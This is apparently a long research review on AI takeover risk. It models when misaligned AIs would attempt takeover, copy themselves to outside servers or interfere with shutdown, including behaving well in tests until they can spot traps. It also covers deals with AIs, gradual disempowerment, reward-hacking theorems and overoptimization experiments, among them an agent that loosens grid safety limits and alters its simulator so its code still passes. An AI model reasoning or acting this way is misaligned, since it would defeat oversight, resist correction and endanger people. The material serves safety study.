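| 0.15 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 23 | 0 |
| 0.45 | 159 | 0 |
| 0.55 | 369 | 0 |
| 0.65 | 631 | 1,000 |
| 0.90 | 977 | 1,000 |

The independent agents give some warning, because the first attempt should come when the chance of success is about 0.14 and would probably fail. But people would have to respond quickly. By the time the chance reached 0.3, 23 agents would be willing to act, and if they all tried independently, the probability that every attempt failed would be about 1 in 3,700.

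Real AI systems are more like the copies, because companies run huge numbers of instances of a few models. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) suggests that copies with identical goals are best described as a single decision-maker if they can coordinate. Whether agents do coordinate is an empirical question. Even without coordination, copies that share a threshold would act at the same time if they all faced the same odds, but they usually don't. For example, an instance that maintains a data centre's security has far better opportunities than one that handles a bakery's invoices.

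Some evidence suggests that copies of one model make the same choices. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) had models choose between a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a sure payment of between 5 and 15. They ran each choice 50 times and estimated the payment at which a model switched from the gamble to the sure payment. For GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6, this point varied by less than 0.04 tokens between runs. For Claude Opus 5 it varied by about 0.3, and it moved by about 1.5 tokens depending on whether the choices appeared together or separately. Copies of most of these models would therefore switch at almost the same point, at least in small bets with stated odds. Mikaelson and colleagues caution that choices between lotteries may not predict what agents do in situations that matter for safety.

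### Agents that fit the rule only partly

The decision rule assumes that the agent has stable goals, cares about what happens after a takeover, and judges its own chances accurately. Current systems may only partly meet these conditions.

If a model pursues different goals in different contexts, its copies will behave more like the independent agents in the table. Takeover attempts would be more scattered and easier to stop, because a plan that takes months will fail if later instances do not continue it.

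An agent that cares only about the near future has little use for power. Carlsmith gives the example of an AI that has to fetch coffee within five minutes. If it cannot take over the world in that time, takeover won't help it. As companies give agents longer tasks, some tasks may eventually last longer than a takeover would take, and power would then be useful for completing them. But Carlsmith considers this a weak part of the classic argument. Training an AI to make money over a year gives it a reason to care about that year, but not about the whole future.

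Errors of judgement make the jump more gradual. Suppose the agent's true chance of success is 0.5, its threshold for attempting takeover is 0.6, and its estimates have a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1. About 16% of its estimates will be above 0.6, so if it makes ten separate assessments, it has an 82% chance of attempting takeover at least once. At a true chance of 0.4, the figure is still 21%. Errors also favour premature attempts, because an agent that underestimates its chances can reassess them later, but one that overestimates them acts at once.

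An agent's uncertainty about its chance of success does not have this effect by itself. If the agent thinks the chance is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.9, it treats it as 0.6. But an AI may suspect that an apparent opportunity is a test. If half of these opportunities are traps, a 0.9 chance in the genuine cases is only 0.45 overall, so the agent complies. If it then learned to recognise the traps, its chance in a genuine case would immediately double to 0.9. This is one reason good behaviour in tests may be weak evidence of how an AI will behave later.

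### Smaller grabs for power

Carlsmith applies the same framework to acts milder than a takeover attempt, such as interfering with a shutdown, acquiring extra resources or copying itself to an outside computer. Suppose our agent could copy itself to an outside server, and it values success at 80, failure at 55 because the operators would only close the security hole, and compliance at 60. It would try once its chance of success passed a threshold of (60 − 55) / (80 − 55) = 0.2. Copying itself is also easier than taking over the world, so the agent would try this much sooner. A series of such acts, each more serious than the last, would look like the gradual rise in danger that the continuous view predicts.

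How operators respond to small offences affects whether an agent ever begins the series. If they retrained every agent they caught, failure might be worth only 10 to the agent, and the threshold for a small offence would rise to 0.71, above the 0.6 for takeover. Strict punishment of small offences could therefore leave takeover as the only offence worth attempting. Ignoring them is also risky, since each success may improve the agent's chances of a full takeover.

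Salib and Goldstein leave this middle ground out of their model. They treat every attack as an attempt to disempower the other side permanently, because anything less invites retaliation. For instance, an AI that killed one chief executive to avoid a shutdown would face retaliation from everyone else. This reasoning is plausible for open violence, but less so for acts people may never notice, such as subtly bad safety research.

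### Offers that make compliance worth more

People could also delay an attempt by making compliance more valuable. Salib and Goldstein, a law professor and a philosopher, model what happens otherwise. If humans and AIs leave each other alone, each side gets a payoff of 3,000. If only one side attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side therefore does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Legal penalties would not deter an AI that already expects to be deleted.

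One proposal would let AIs make contracts, own property and sue. An AI could then, for example, develop a vaccine in exchange for computing time to use as it likes. In the model behind this proposal, each trade has a payoff of 3 for each side, so after 1,667 trades each has gained more than the 5,000 it could have won by attacking.

That calculation gives future trades the same weight as present ones. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting the future would only mean that more trades are needed, but this is false if the discount rate is constant. If each trade counts for 99% as much as the one before, the total cannot exceed 300, however many trades there are. To reach 5,000, that figure would have to be more than 99.94%. The numbers are only illustrative, and larger trades would raise the total, but the argument works only if the parties are patient and the exchanges are profitable.

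Rights may also improve an AI's chance of winning, since it could spend its earnings on computing power or political influence. Salib and Goldstein would make the rights conditional on the AI not using its wealth to become more dangerous. They accept that no offer would work on an AI that could win while losing almost nothing and had no use for human labour.

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that compliance could be very cheap to buy. A risk-neutral AI values a 50% chance of controlling the universe as highly as certain control of half of it, so no ordinary payment would satisfy it. The proposal is to train AIs for which extra resources quickly lose their value. In the main example, an AI's utility from w dollars is

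u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

$500 gives this AI more than 99% of its maximum possible utility. It would rather have a 51% chance of $394 than a 50% chance of the universe, and the payment comes to about 10 cents a day.

The decision rule limits what such an offer can achieve. If a takeover is worth 1 to this AI and a failure 0, it attempts a takeover once its chance of success exceeds the chance that people will actually pay, multiplied by the utility of the payment. A larger payment raises this threshold towards the chance of payment but never above it. An AI that is 90% sure of being paid complies until its chance of success approaches 90%, then switches to attempting a takeover as abruptly as before.

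Too much risk aversion causes a different problem. An extremely cautious AI would rather steal $10 with a 99% chance of success than accept a 51% chance of $394.

Nobody knows yet whether developers can produce the right degree of risk aversion. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) found that training could make fairly small language models risk-averse in unfamiliar settings, but did not establish whether their preferences were coherent enough for a deal. Forethought reports early experiments in which risk aversion learned at low stakes carried over substantially, though imperfectly, to astronomically high ones. Researchers can't safely train an AI on a real opportunity to take over, so they haven't tested whether risk aversion would carry over to one.

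Without such training, models have been growing less risk-averse. Mikaelson and colleagues found a steady decline in risk aversion across OpenAI's full-size models from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.6, which was almost exactly risk-neutral. Claude Opus 5 was an exception among the newest models, so the trend is not inevitable.

AIs' attitudes to risk strongly affect when the first takeover attempts would come. If an AI values takeover a million times as much as compliance, and loses nothing by failing, any chance of success above one in a million justifies an attempt, unless it expects a better opportunity later. A risk-averse AI would wait until it was likely to win. In the forum discussion of *Risk-averse AIs*, one participant set out a case for keeping AIs risk-neutral, because they would probably try too early, fail and get caught. A reader of Forethought's newsletter similarly worried that risk-averse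 AIs would rebel only when nobody could stop them. The reply was that an AI could reveal its misalignment in return for payment, which would warn people without the damage of a failed attempt.

That answer depends on the AI accepting the deal. In Redwood Research's version, developers would put the payment into a foundation that represents the AI's interests, and the AI would stop any sabotage and show how it was misaligned. The main obstacle is trust, because an AI may be unable to tell a genuine offer from a trick. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* notes that AIs are in a weak position to judge what is true because humans have so much control over them.

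*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* says a deal's feasibility is roughly the product of four factors, so there is no deal if any of them is zero: what the AI gains, what humans gain, how far the AI can trust humans, and how far humans can trust the AI. Evidence of misalignment is the easiest thing to buy because people can check it immediately, whereas they cannot check a promise never to attempt takeover. The essay also warns that fast progress could leave very little time for deals, because developers might go within a single generation from a model they can control without paying it to one that no credible payment would satisfy.

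### Losing control without a takeover attempt

In Sotala's "gradual takeover", companies, governments and individuals hand one function after another to AI systems because each handover is profitable. They know this is risky, but eventually too much depends on the systems for anyone to remove them, so no AI has to seize control.

*What failure looks like*, a 2019 essay by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, describes one way that gradually improving AI could lead to catastrophe. AI makes it easier to achieve goals that people can measure, but those are often only rough substitutes for what people want. For example, a police force could use AI to reduce the number of reported crimes without making anyone safer. At first, the measures and the real goals mostly improve together. As the systems become more powerful, the measures increasingly improve without the real goals improving, and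 human judgement has less and less influence on society's direction. The essay also includes a more sudden ending, in which systems that have learned to seek influence stop cooperating during a crisis. A gradual loss of human influence and an abrupt turn could therefore be parts of the same catastrophe.

*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that institutions serve people partly because they need them. States need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers. A government that gets most of its revenue from taxes on wages needs its citizens to have jobs. If AI did most of the work and the government taxed AI companies instead, it would have less reason to listen to its citizens, and they would have less power to pressure it.

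Deals with AIs would not prevent a peaceful transfer of power to them, because in such a transfer no AI is choosing between compliance and rebellion. Property rights for AIs might speed it up by letting them accumulate wealth lawfully. One reader of Carlsmith's framework argued that a peaceful transfer would be much better than a violent one and not very bad in itself, but another was alarmed by it.

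A gradual loss of control can still pass a point of no return. A hospital that replaces its billing clerks with software can hire new ones within a month, but a country that has trained no doctors for thirty years has nobody left to teach new ones. People may not notice when the change becomes irreversible, because each year's decision can look like the last.

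## Mathematical results on agents that optimise a flawed objective

Christiano's police force, which reduces reported crime without making anyone safer, pursues a flawed objective. An AI system's proxy reward is the score it maximises, and the true reward is what its designers want. Reward hacking means gaining a high proxy reward in a way that lowers or ignores the true one. Several groups have proved theorems about what happens as an agent gets better at maximising a proxy. The harm in these theorems comes from maximising the wrong measure, so the agents need not want power.

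### A capable agent with a fixed objective

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) contains the result that deals most directly with catastrophe. In its model, a designer's true reward function scores every possible outcome from −1 to 1 but is too complicated to write down, so the designer gives an agent a proxy. The agent learns how its environment works, then picks the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected proxy reward. The paper calls this objective consequentialist because it depends only on outcomes, so rewarding an AI for copying human actions would not count.

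They define catastrophe by comparing the agent with two others that know nothing about what the designer wants. The first also knows nothing about the environment, like a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network, which falls over and lies there, useless but harmless. The second understands the environment perfectly and maximises an arbitrary reward, so it might rearrange the world into something unrecognisable. They set the safety threshold between the two agents' average results and count any average result below it as catastrophic.

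This definition makes the best uninformed behaviour safe from the outset, so the theorem's real content concerns capable agents. It uses mutual information, which here measures how many bits the proxy carries about the true reward. The designer has to convey at least that many bits. For a capable agent to stay above the safety threshold, the theorem requires

bits ≥ D / p

Here p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, averaged over possible environments and taken for the most attainable outcome. D is a KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. If V is the safety threshold and b is the arbitrary-reward agent's average result plus half its standard deviation, then

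D = V log₂(V/b) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − b))

The division by p reflects the need for backup plans. If each outcome is attainable in only one out of 1,000 environments, the agent will go through about 1,000 outcomes on its list before it finds one it can bring about. The designer must therefore have conveyed enough information to put about 1,000 good outcomes at the top of the list.

If V = 0.5 and b is one in a million, D is about 9 bits. If p is one in a billion, the designer then needs at least 9 billion bits, or 1.1 gigabytes. Marklund and colleagues suggest that a coding agent would need far more, because specifying one safe outcome might take terabytes and the agent would need millions or billions of such outcomes. Nobody has measured p or b for a real system, so it is unclear whether the requirement is impossible to meet or just large. Meeting it would not guarantee safety, because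 it is only a minimum.

In their example of a catastrophe, a coding agent runs the software for an energy grid. Its proxy objective measures the number of power cuts and whether the code passes simulation tests. Most power cuts are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the code still passes. The designer could forbid both tricks after discovering them, but could not list every other trick in advance.

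The theorem assumes that the reward of one outcome reveals nothing about the reward of any other, so an agent that knew a blackout on Monday was bad would have no evidence that a blackout on Tuesday was bad too. An extended version sorts outcomes into clusters and lets the agent generalise perfectly within each one. Marklund and colleagues argue that this hardly helps, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together. That is doubtful for broad clusters such as "the grid runs as it did last year", which covers a vast number of detailed outcomes. A capable agent could almost always bring about one of them, so p is close to 1 and the need for millions of backup plans disappears.

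### Between harmless and catastrophic

This theorem compares an agent that knows nothing about its environment with one that knows everything about it and chooses perfectly. It shows that if the proxy carries too little information, the agent eventually becomes dangerous as its capability grows, but it doesn't show whether the risk jumps at a threshold or rises gradually between these two extremes.

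A further result, which Marklund and colleagues call Goldilocks' law, does vary the agent's capability. The agent weighs expected proxy reward against the KL divergence between its behaviour and a mix of the best uninformed policies, and the optimisation pressure, λ, sets how much the proxy counts. If some policies in the mix have higher true reward than others, then however few bits the designer can convey, there is a proxy and a pressure that make the agent do better on average than any uninformed policy. The right amount of capability can therefore be both safe and valuable. The theorem does not show that every proxy has such a pressure, how to find it, or how steeply the true reward falls at higher pressures.

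In a small example of an intermediate case, an agent samples n options at random and takes the one with the highest proxy score. One option in 1,000 has the highest proxy score but a disastrous true value of −10. The other options have true values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the proxy ranks them correctly. The agent picks the disastrous option with probability 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

| Options sampled | Chance of disaster | Average true value |
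|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.49 |
| 9 | 0.9% | 0.80 |
| 100 | 9.5% | −0.06 |
| 1,000 | 63% | −6.0 |
| 5,000 | 99.3% | −9.9 |

The average value of the chosen option peaks at a sample of nine options and then falls smoothly, but in each run the value rises slowly towards 1, then drops by about 11 when the disastrous option enters the sample. In half of all runs, the disastrous option does not appear among the first 690 or so options.

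Here the continuous view describes the average across runs, and the threshold view describes each run. Someone who watched 1,000 independent agents sample 100 options each would see about 95 disasters, which is plenty of warning, but someone who watched only one agent would have about a 90% chance of seeing none. A global catastrophe is more like the single run, unless smaller failures of the same kind come first.

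Using λ instead of sampling produces the logistic curve described earlier. If the disastrous option beats all the others by d points on the proxy, and the others tie, the agent chooses it with probability

P = 1 / (1 + 999e^(−dλ))

With d = 1 and one disastrous option in 1,000, this probability climbs from 10% to 90% as λ rises from 4.7 to 9.1, passing 50% at 6.9. If the disastrous option is one in a million, the climb is just as steep but the midpoint moves to 13.8. At half the midpoint pressure, a tester would see the disaster 3% of the time in the first case but only 0.1% of the time in the second. A rarer flaw therefore takes more pressure to appear, and testers get less warning of it at the same fraction of the midpoint pressure.

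An agent that maximises a flawed objective will choose a bad option even if that option scores only slightly higher than the others. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible outputs. The worst one normally appears 2% of the time and scores 0.64, while the best one scores 0.62. A system that always picks the highest-scoring output would produce the worst one every time.

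### Where the true reward starts to fall

Outcomes can decline even when no available option is disastrous. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies proxies that leave out something people care about. One of its examples is a recommendation system that optimises ad revenue and engagement quality but ignores content diversity and the community's well-being.

In a simplified version, ad revenue x and well-being y always add up to 4, and the true value is 2 − e^(−x) − e^(−y), so each extra unit of either adds less than the one before. The system starts with no revenue and a true value of 0.98. As it shifts resources to revenue, the true value rises to 1.73 at an even split. It then falls smoothly but at an increasing rate, to 0.98 when well-being reaches 0 and −5.4 when well-being reaches −2. Researchers call the range beyond the peak, where further gains in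 the proxy (here, revenue) reduce the true value, overoptimization.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that with trade-offs of this kind, optimising any incomplete proxy eventually lowers the true value below any given level, provided that what the proxy omits can get bad enough. But if well-being in the example could not fall below 0, the system would end with the same true value it started with.

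They also prove that each round of optimisation improves the world if people regularly update the proxy to cover whatever currently matters most, and if the system never damages one thing without gaining something else. The system must also change the world slowly compared with the time people need to react, and must not stop them from updating its goal. Someone who checked the recommendation system after every half unit of revenue could stop it near the peak, but someone who first checked after six units would find the damage already done, even though the decline was smooth.

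*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains geometrically why progress can reverse at a particular point. Goodhart's law is the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The paper represents each policy as a point in a many-sided solid, and each reward as a direction to move in.

A walker wants to go north but follows a compass that points north-east. On open ground, every step takes her further north. Then she meets a wall that runs from west-north-west to east-south-east. To get as far north-east as she can, she follows the wall east-south-east, and every step then takes her south. Her position changes continuously, but her northward progress reverses as soon as she reaches the wall.

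A small change in the compass's direction can move her final position a long way. If the compass pointed 20 degrees east of north, she would follow the wall to its western end, but at 25 degrees she would end up at the eastern end. Similarly, a slightly worse proxy can cause training to produce a completely different policy.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives another case in which a small error has a large effect. In a version with simplified numbers, an agent earns 100 points each time it reaches a goal, which takes 50 steps, so it averages 2 points per step. If the designer also gives it 1 point for each step it stands at the door to the goal, it will still go through, but at 5 points per step it does best by standing at the door forever.

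Karwowski and colleagues tested small simulated environments, including grids and randomly generated tasks, and found that the true reward peaked and then fell in 19.3% of experiments. They also derived a rule that prevents this fall by ending training when the proxy starts to improve too slowly. The rule requires an upper limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. It prevented every fall in the tests, but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The walker with the 20-degree error, for example, would stop at the wall when it could have gone further north.

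Not every proxy produces a rise and then a fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that a proxy that overrates every option by the same amount is harmless because it still ranks them correctly. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) describe four possible curves for agents that choose the best of n samples: steady improvement, a rise then a fall, a fall then a rise, and immediate decline. Their "hacking threshold" is the point where a smooth curve peaks, rather than a sudden jump.

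Khalaf and colleagues also state that the curve changes direction at most once for any bounded true reward. That claim seems too strong. If the top 10% of options by proxy score were worthless but the top 0.01% were excellent, the true reward could rise, fall and rise again as n increased.

According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), optimisation stays useful when extremely good options are more common than extremely large errors in the proxy. When such errors are more common, strong optimisation mostly selects options with large errors, and in the worst cases the true value falls without limit.

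### How small a flaw is enough

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy unhackable if raising it can never lower the true reward. In their example, a robot earns a true reward of 1 for each of three rooms it cleans. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning only the attic scores higher than cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot must either clean each room or leave it.

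That changes if the robot can act at random. Suppose it always cleans the kitchen, and it cleans the bedroom 90% of the time. This plan earns a proxy reward of 0.9 and a true reward of 1.9. Cleaning only the attic earns 1 on both, so the worse plan now has the higher proxy reward.

Skalse and colleagues prove that if an agent can choose any probabilities for its actions, every proxy is hackable unless it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or rates them all equally. If the agent has only a finite list of policies, some imperfect proxies are unhackable. But an agent will not necessarily hack a hackable proxy, and the theorem covers trivial losses as well as disasters.

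In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) ask how small a flaw in an agent's objective can lead to the worst possible outcome. They describe an agent that controls two railway switches, where one of the four possible settings causes a crash. The agent could agree with people about the other three and still value the crash most. With ten switches and 1,024 settings, an agent could agree with people on 99.9% of them and still aim for a crash.

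They prove that, in a continuous world, such a proxy exists no matter how closely a test requires the agent's values to match human ones, because the disagreement can be confined to a tiny region. An agent that cares about everything people care about can still weigh those things differently. For example, a restaurant agent that values both the number of meals and customers' satisfaction might sacrifice satisfaction completely to serve more meals.

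These theorems describe what happens as optimising power increases without limit. They apply both to an agent that moves gradually towards its favourite outcome and to one that goes straight there, so they do not favour either view of risk. They show that disastrous proxies exist, but Cross and colleagues do not estimate how often training would produce one, and they expect the most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned.

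### From the models to trained systems

Trained systems differ from these agents in several ways. Developers usually stop training early and keep a language model close to an earlier version of itself. Marklund and colleagues count both practices as limits on capability. Developers then usually release the model with its parameters frozen. A frozen model no longer explicitly maximises anything, but it may still act as if it did. Marklund and colleagues leave open the question of when such a model is safe.

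Developers build real proxies from human ratings, judgements by other AI systems, and programs that check answers, and the flaws in these proxies are also not randomly scattered. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), strong optimisation pushes a model towards unusual outputs, where the scoring system had few training examples. This makes failures more likely than the one-in-1,000 example suggests, but it gives developers some idea of where to look for them.

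Optimisation pressure also differs from agency. The agent in the sampling example does not plan and has no concept of a disaster, so serious harm does not require strategic awareness. But none of these models includes an agent that follows the decision rule above, behaving well until its chance of a successful takeover is high enough. A smooth curve in these models therefore does not rule out a jump in risk from such an agent.

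Experiments have measured overoptimisation in trained language models, but only at levels of optimisation pressure that researchers could apply and with failures they could survive. In the logistic example, the shape of the curve depends on how rare the disastrous option is and how much higher it scores on the proxy than the alternatives, and nobody knows either number for the failures that matter most.

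## Experiments that measure harm as optimization increases

Researchers measure overoptimization in a language model by optimizing the model against a proxy and repeatedly checking its answers against a better standard. Later experiments build on the version that Gao, Schulman and Hilton devised in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022).

The researchers started from a common way to train chatbots. People compare pairs of answers and choose the better one, and a neural network called a reward model learns to predict their choices by giving each answer a score. Developers then optimise the chatbot to get high scores. The score is called the proxy reward, and what people actually prefer is called the true reward.

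Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human judges because asking people to judge answers at every stage would have cost too much. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. It compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of those comparisons to train proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and treated the gold model's score as the true reward.

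They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers to a question, and the one with the highest proxy score is kept. In reinforcement learning, training repeatedly adjusts the language model itself so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

### The two laws

Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model's answers and the original model's. If R is the gain in true reward since the start, best-of-n sampling follows

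R = d(a − b·d)

and reinforcement learning follows

R = d(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b come from fitting the curves to data. A larger a means faster early gains, and a larger b means the proxy's flaws do more damage. The second law probably fails very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

The usual formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n sampling is log n − (n − 1)/n, in nats. The table shows the first law's results for the illustrative values a = 1 and b = 0.2.

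| Answers sampled (n) | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.9 | 1.18 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.4 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.2 | 1.16 |
| 200 billion | 25.0 | 5.0 | 0 |

The true reward peaks at d = 2.5 and returns to its starting level at d = 5, with no sudden drop in between. In practice, nobody would reach d = 5 by sampling, because it would take about 200 billion answers to each question.

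Reinforcement learning can go much further, because each training step builds on the last. Gao and colleagues found that the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, the second law peaks at d = 2.7 and returns to the starting level at d = 7.4. A run that peaked after 1,000 steps would therefore lose all its gains by about step 2,700.

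Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n law when they had results only up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. This test was less demanding than the sixtyfold increase in n suggests, because d rose by only 30%.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the KL formula gives an upper limit on the KL divergence, not its exact value. If a model can give only two answers, each half the time, the divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats, however large n is. The formula is close to exact when the model is unlikely to give the same answer twice, as with long answers.

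### Smooth averages, uneven answers

The curves average over many questions, and results for a single question can vary erratically. One question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 answers by proxy score was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 30 was about stirring liquids and scored −0.15, the best of 100 described a tornado and scored −0.34, and the best of 30,000 described a pothole and scored 0.55. The proxy score never fell as the number of answers increased.

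A smooth average can hide jumps in single cases, as in the previous section's sampling example, so the curve does not show how bad individual answers can get.

### What moves the peak

Larger proxies had a smaller b, so the true reward peaked later and higher. The change was gradual enough for Gao and colleagues to predict the height of the peak from the proxy's size. More training data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Proxies trained on fewer were barely better than chance, whatever their size. How well a proxy learned therefore had a threshold, and crossing it made the optimised models better.

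Penalising the model for moving away from its original version had the same effect as stopping training early and did not raise the peak. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

Collecting new comparisons and retraining the proxy during optimisation should help more. If k rounds of training each cover an equal share of the distance d, and a and b stay the same, the second law implies an extra gain of b·d·log k. In the example with a = 1 and b = 0.5, a run to d = 7.4 gains nothing in one round, 2.6 in two and 5.1 in four. Doubling the rounds always adds the same amount, so each further round adds less than the one before. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* also reports diminishing gains from retraining.

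### Overoptimization without a reward model

Some newer methods train the language model directly on pairs of better and worse answers, without a separate reward model that it could exploit as a proxy. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) tested three such methods for overoptimization, using models with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. The models summarised Reddit posts, and GPT-4 judged whether each summary was better than one from the dataset.

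Quality again rose and then fell as the KL divergence increased. Models that could move far from the original did best after only a quarter of the training data, then got worse. Gao and colleagues' law for reinforcement learning fitted the results well, but a quadratic in d, the same shape as their best-of-n law, fitted about equally well, so the rise and fall is better established than the exact formula.

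Rafailov and colleagues explain the fall with a small example. Suppose the data cover only two of three possible answers, and people disagree about which of the two is better. A model that gives each of these answers half the time fits the data perfectly, but so does one that always gives the third answer. Real preference data cover a tiny share of all possible answers, so training can drift towards answers that nobody has judged.

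### Do more capable models overoptimise more?

Gao and colleagues compared language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and found that the larger model did not exploit the same proxy sooner, although it might be expected to if danger grows with capability. The larger model gave better answers from the start and gained less from optimisation, but its true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The gap between the proxy score and the gold score was also almost the same.

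Later results differ on whether larger models overoptimize more. Rafailov and colleagues found that their smallest model overoptimized most, almost from the beginning, while the largest showed little or no overoptimization under one of the three methods. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained models to write stories that other language models judged. When the judges reasoned before giving a verdict, a model with 8 billion parameters peaked at about step 130 and one with 4 billion at about step 320. Two smaller models were still near their best when the recorded training ended at about step 460. When the judges didn't reason first, larger models reached higher quality and did not show this early decline.

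Size therefore has no consistent effect in these experiments, and none of them showed a size at which overoptimization suddenly began. But all these models are small by 2026 standards, and size is only a rough measure of capability.

The quality of the judge seems to matter more. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models to answer medical and science questions, with another model judging the answers against a checklist. A panel of stronger models then checked whether each model deserved the points it had newly gained. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the share of undeserved points rose during training by 26 percentage points in medicine and 12 in science, then levelled off. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, the share showed no upward trend but stayed between 15% and 28%.

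### How much optimisation the data can support

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, ask how far developers can safely optimise with a given amount of preference data. They find that the largest achievable gain in true reward is roughly proportional to

√min(K, log M)

where K is the KL divergence that developers allow and M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. Whichever of K and log M is smaller sets the limit.

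The square root and the logarithm come from a simple selection problem. If the true rewards of possible answers follow a bell curve, the best of m random answers is about √(2 log m) standard deviations above average. Each further improvement therefore requires many more answers, and developers can recognise a good answer only if they have enough comparisons.

Under the simplest form of the rule, 1,000 comparisons support about 6.9 nats of optimization. Optimizing further brings no more benefit and risks overoptimization. A million comparisons support 13.8 nats, so a thousand times as much data raises the achievable gain by only about 41%.

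To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 billion to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each of 128 new questions they generated 8,192 answers, then used best-of-n sampling to find the highest average true reward that each proxy could reach. With the smallest proxy, √log M accounted for 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 80% for √M and 57% for M itself. When they added random noise that changed about a third of the labels, √log M still accounted for about 95%.

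These results show clearly that the benefit of more data grows very slowly. They are weaker evidence for the square-root form, because plain log M accounted for 99.0% of the variation with the smallest proxy and did slightly better than √log M when the labels were noisy. The square-root form had a clearer advantage with the two larger proxies.

The rule helps developers decide when to stop, but it only sets an upper limit on the gain and does not estimate how much harm follows if they continue. The theory also assumes that rewards follow a bell curve, which makes extremely bad answers extremely rare. When Aouad and colleagues plotted the gold scores for four questions, all four distributions leaned towards the low end.

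### Errors with heavy tails

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that keeping the KL divergence small can fail to keep developers safe, although the experiments above might suggest otherwise. They treat the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error, and ask how quickly larger errors become rarer. In a light-tailed distribution, such as adult height, extreme values become rare so quickly that nobody is ten times taller than average. Extreme values are more common in a heavy-tailed distribution such as wealth, where a few people are many thousands of times richer than average.

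For example, suppose the chance that an answer's error exceeds t is 1/t³. An error above one million then occurs in one answer in a billion billion. A model that gave such an answer to one question in 100,000, and otherwise behaved like the original, would raise its average proxy reward by at least 10. Its KL divergence from the original would be only 0.0003 nats, far less than the 0.19 nats produced by picking the better of two answers. If the error were light-tailed, with a chance of e^(−t) of exceeding t, the same change would produce a KL divergence of about 10 nats.

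When the errors are heavy-tailed, the proxy reward can therefore rise without limit while the true reward does not improve and the KL divergence shrinks towards zero. A developer tracking the KL divergence would see almost no change. If the rare answers were harmful, a test of 1,000 answers would have a 99% chance of missing all of them.

Kwa and colleagues prove that such models exist, but not that training will produce them. They think ordinary training is more likely to increase the reward and the KL divergence together. They also tested two public reward models and found scores that mostly looked light-tailed. They then searched for text that would get an undeservedly high score from the larger model. Using the best text they found in 1% of answers would have required 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average score by only 0.03.

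That is reassuring about chatbots, but AI agents may have other kinds of reward. Kwa and colleagues give the example of an agent that trades stocks for profit. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, and capping the reward to avoid the problem would remove the agent's incentive to avoid huge losses.

Light tails do not fully explain the measured curves either. Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are light-tailed and unrelated to the true reward, enough optimisation raises the true reward without limit, but Gao and colleagues saw it fall. The errors were probably related to the true reward, because answers that a proxy overrates tend to be bad in other ways. For example, a proxy that has learned to associate length with quality may give its highest scores to answers that are far too long.

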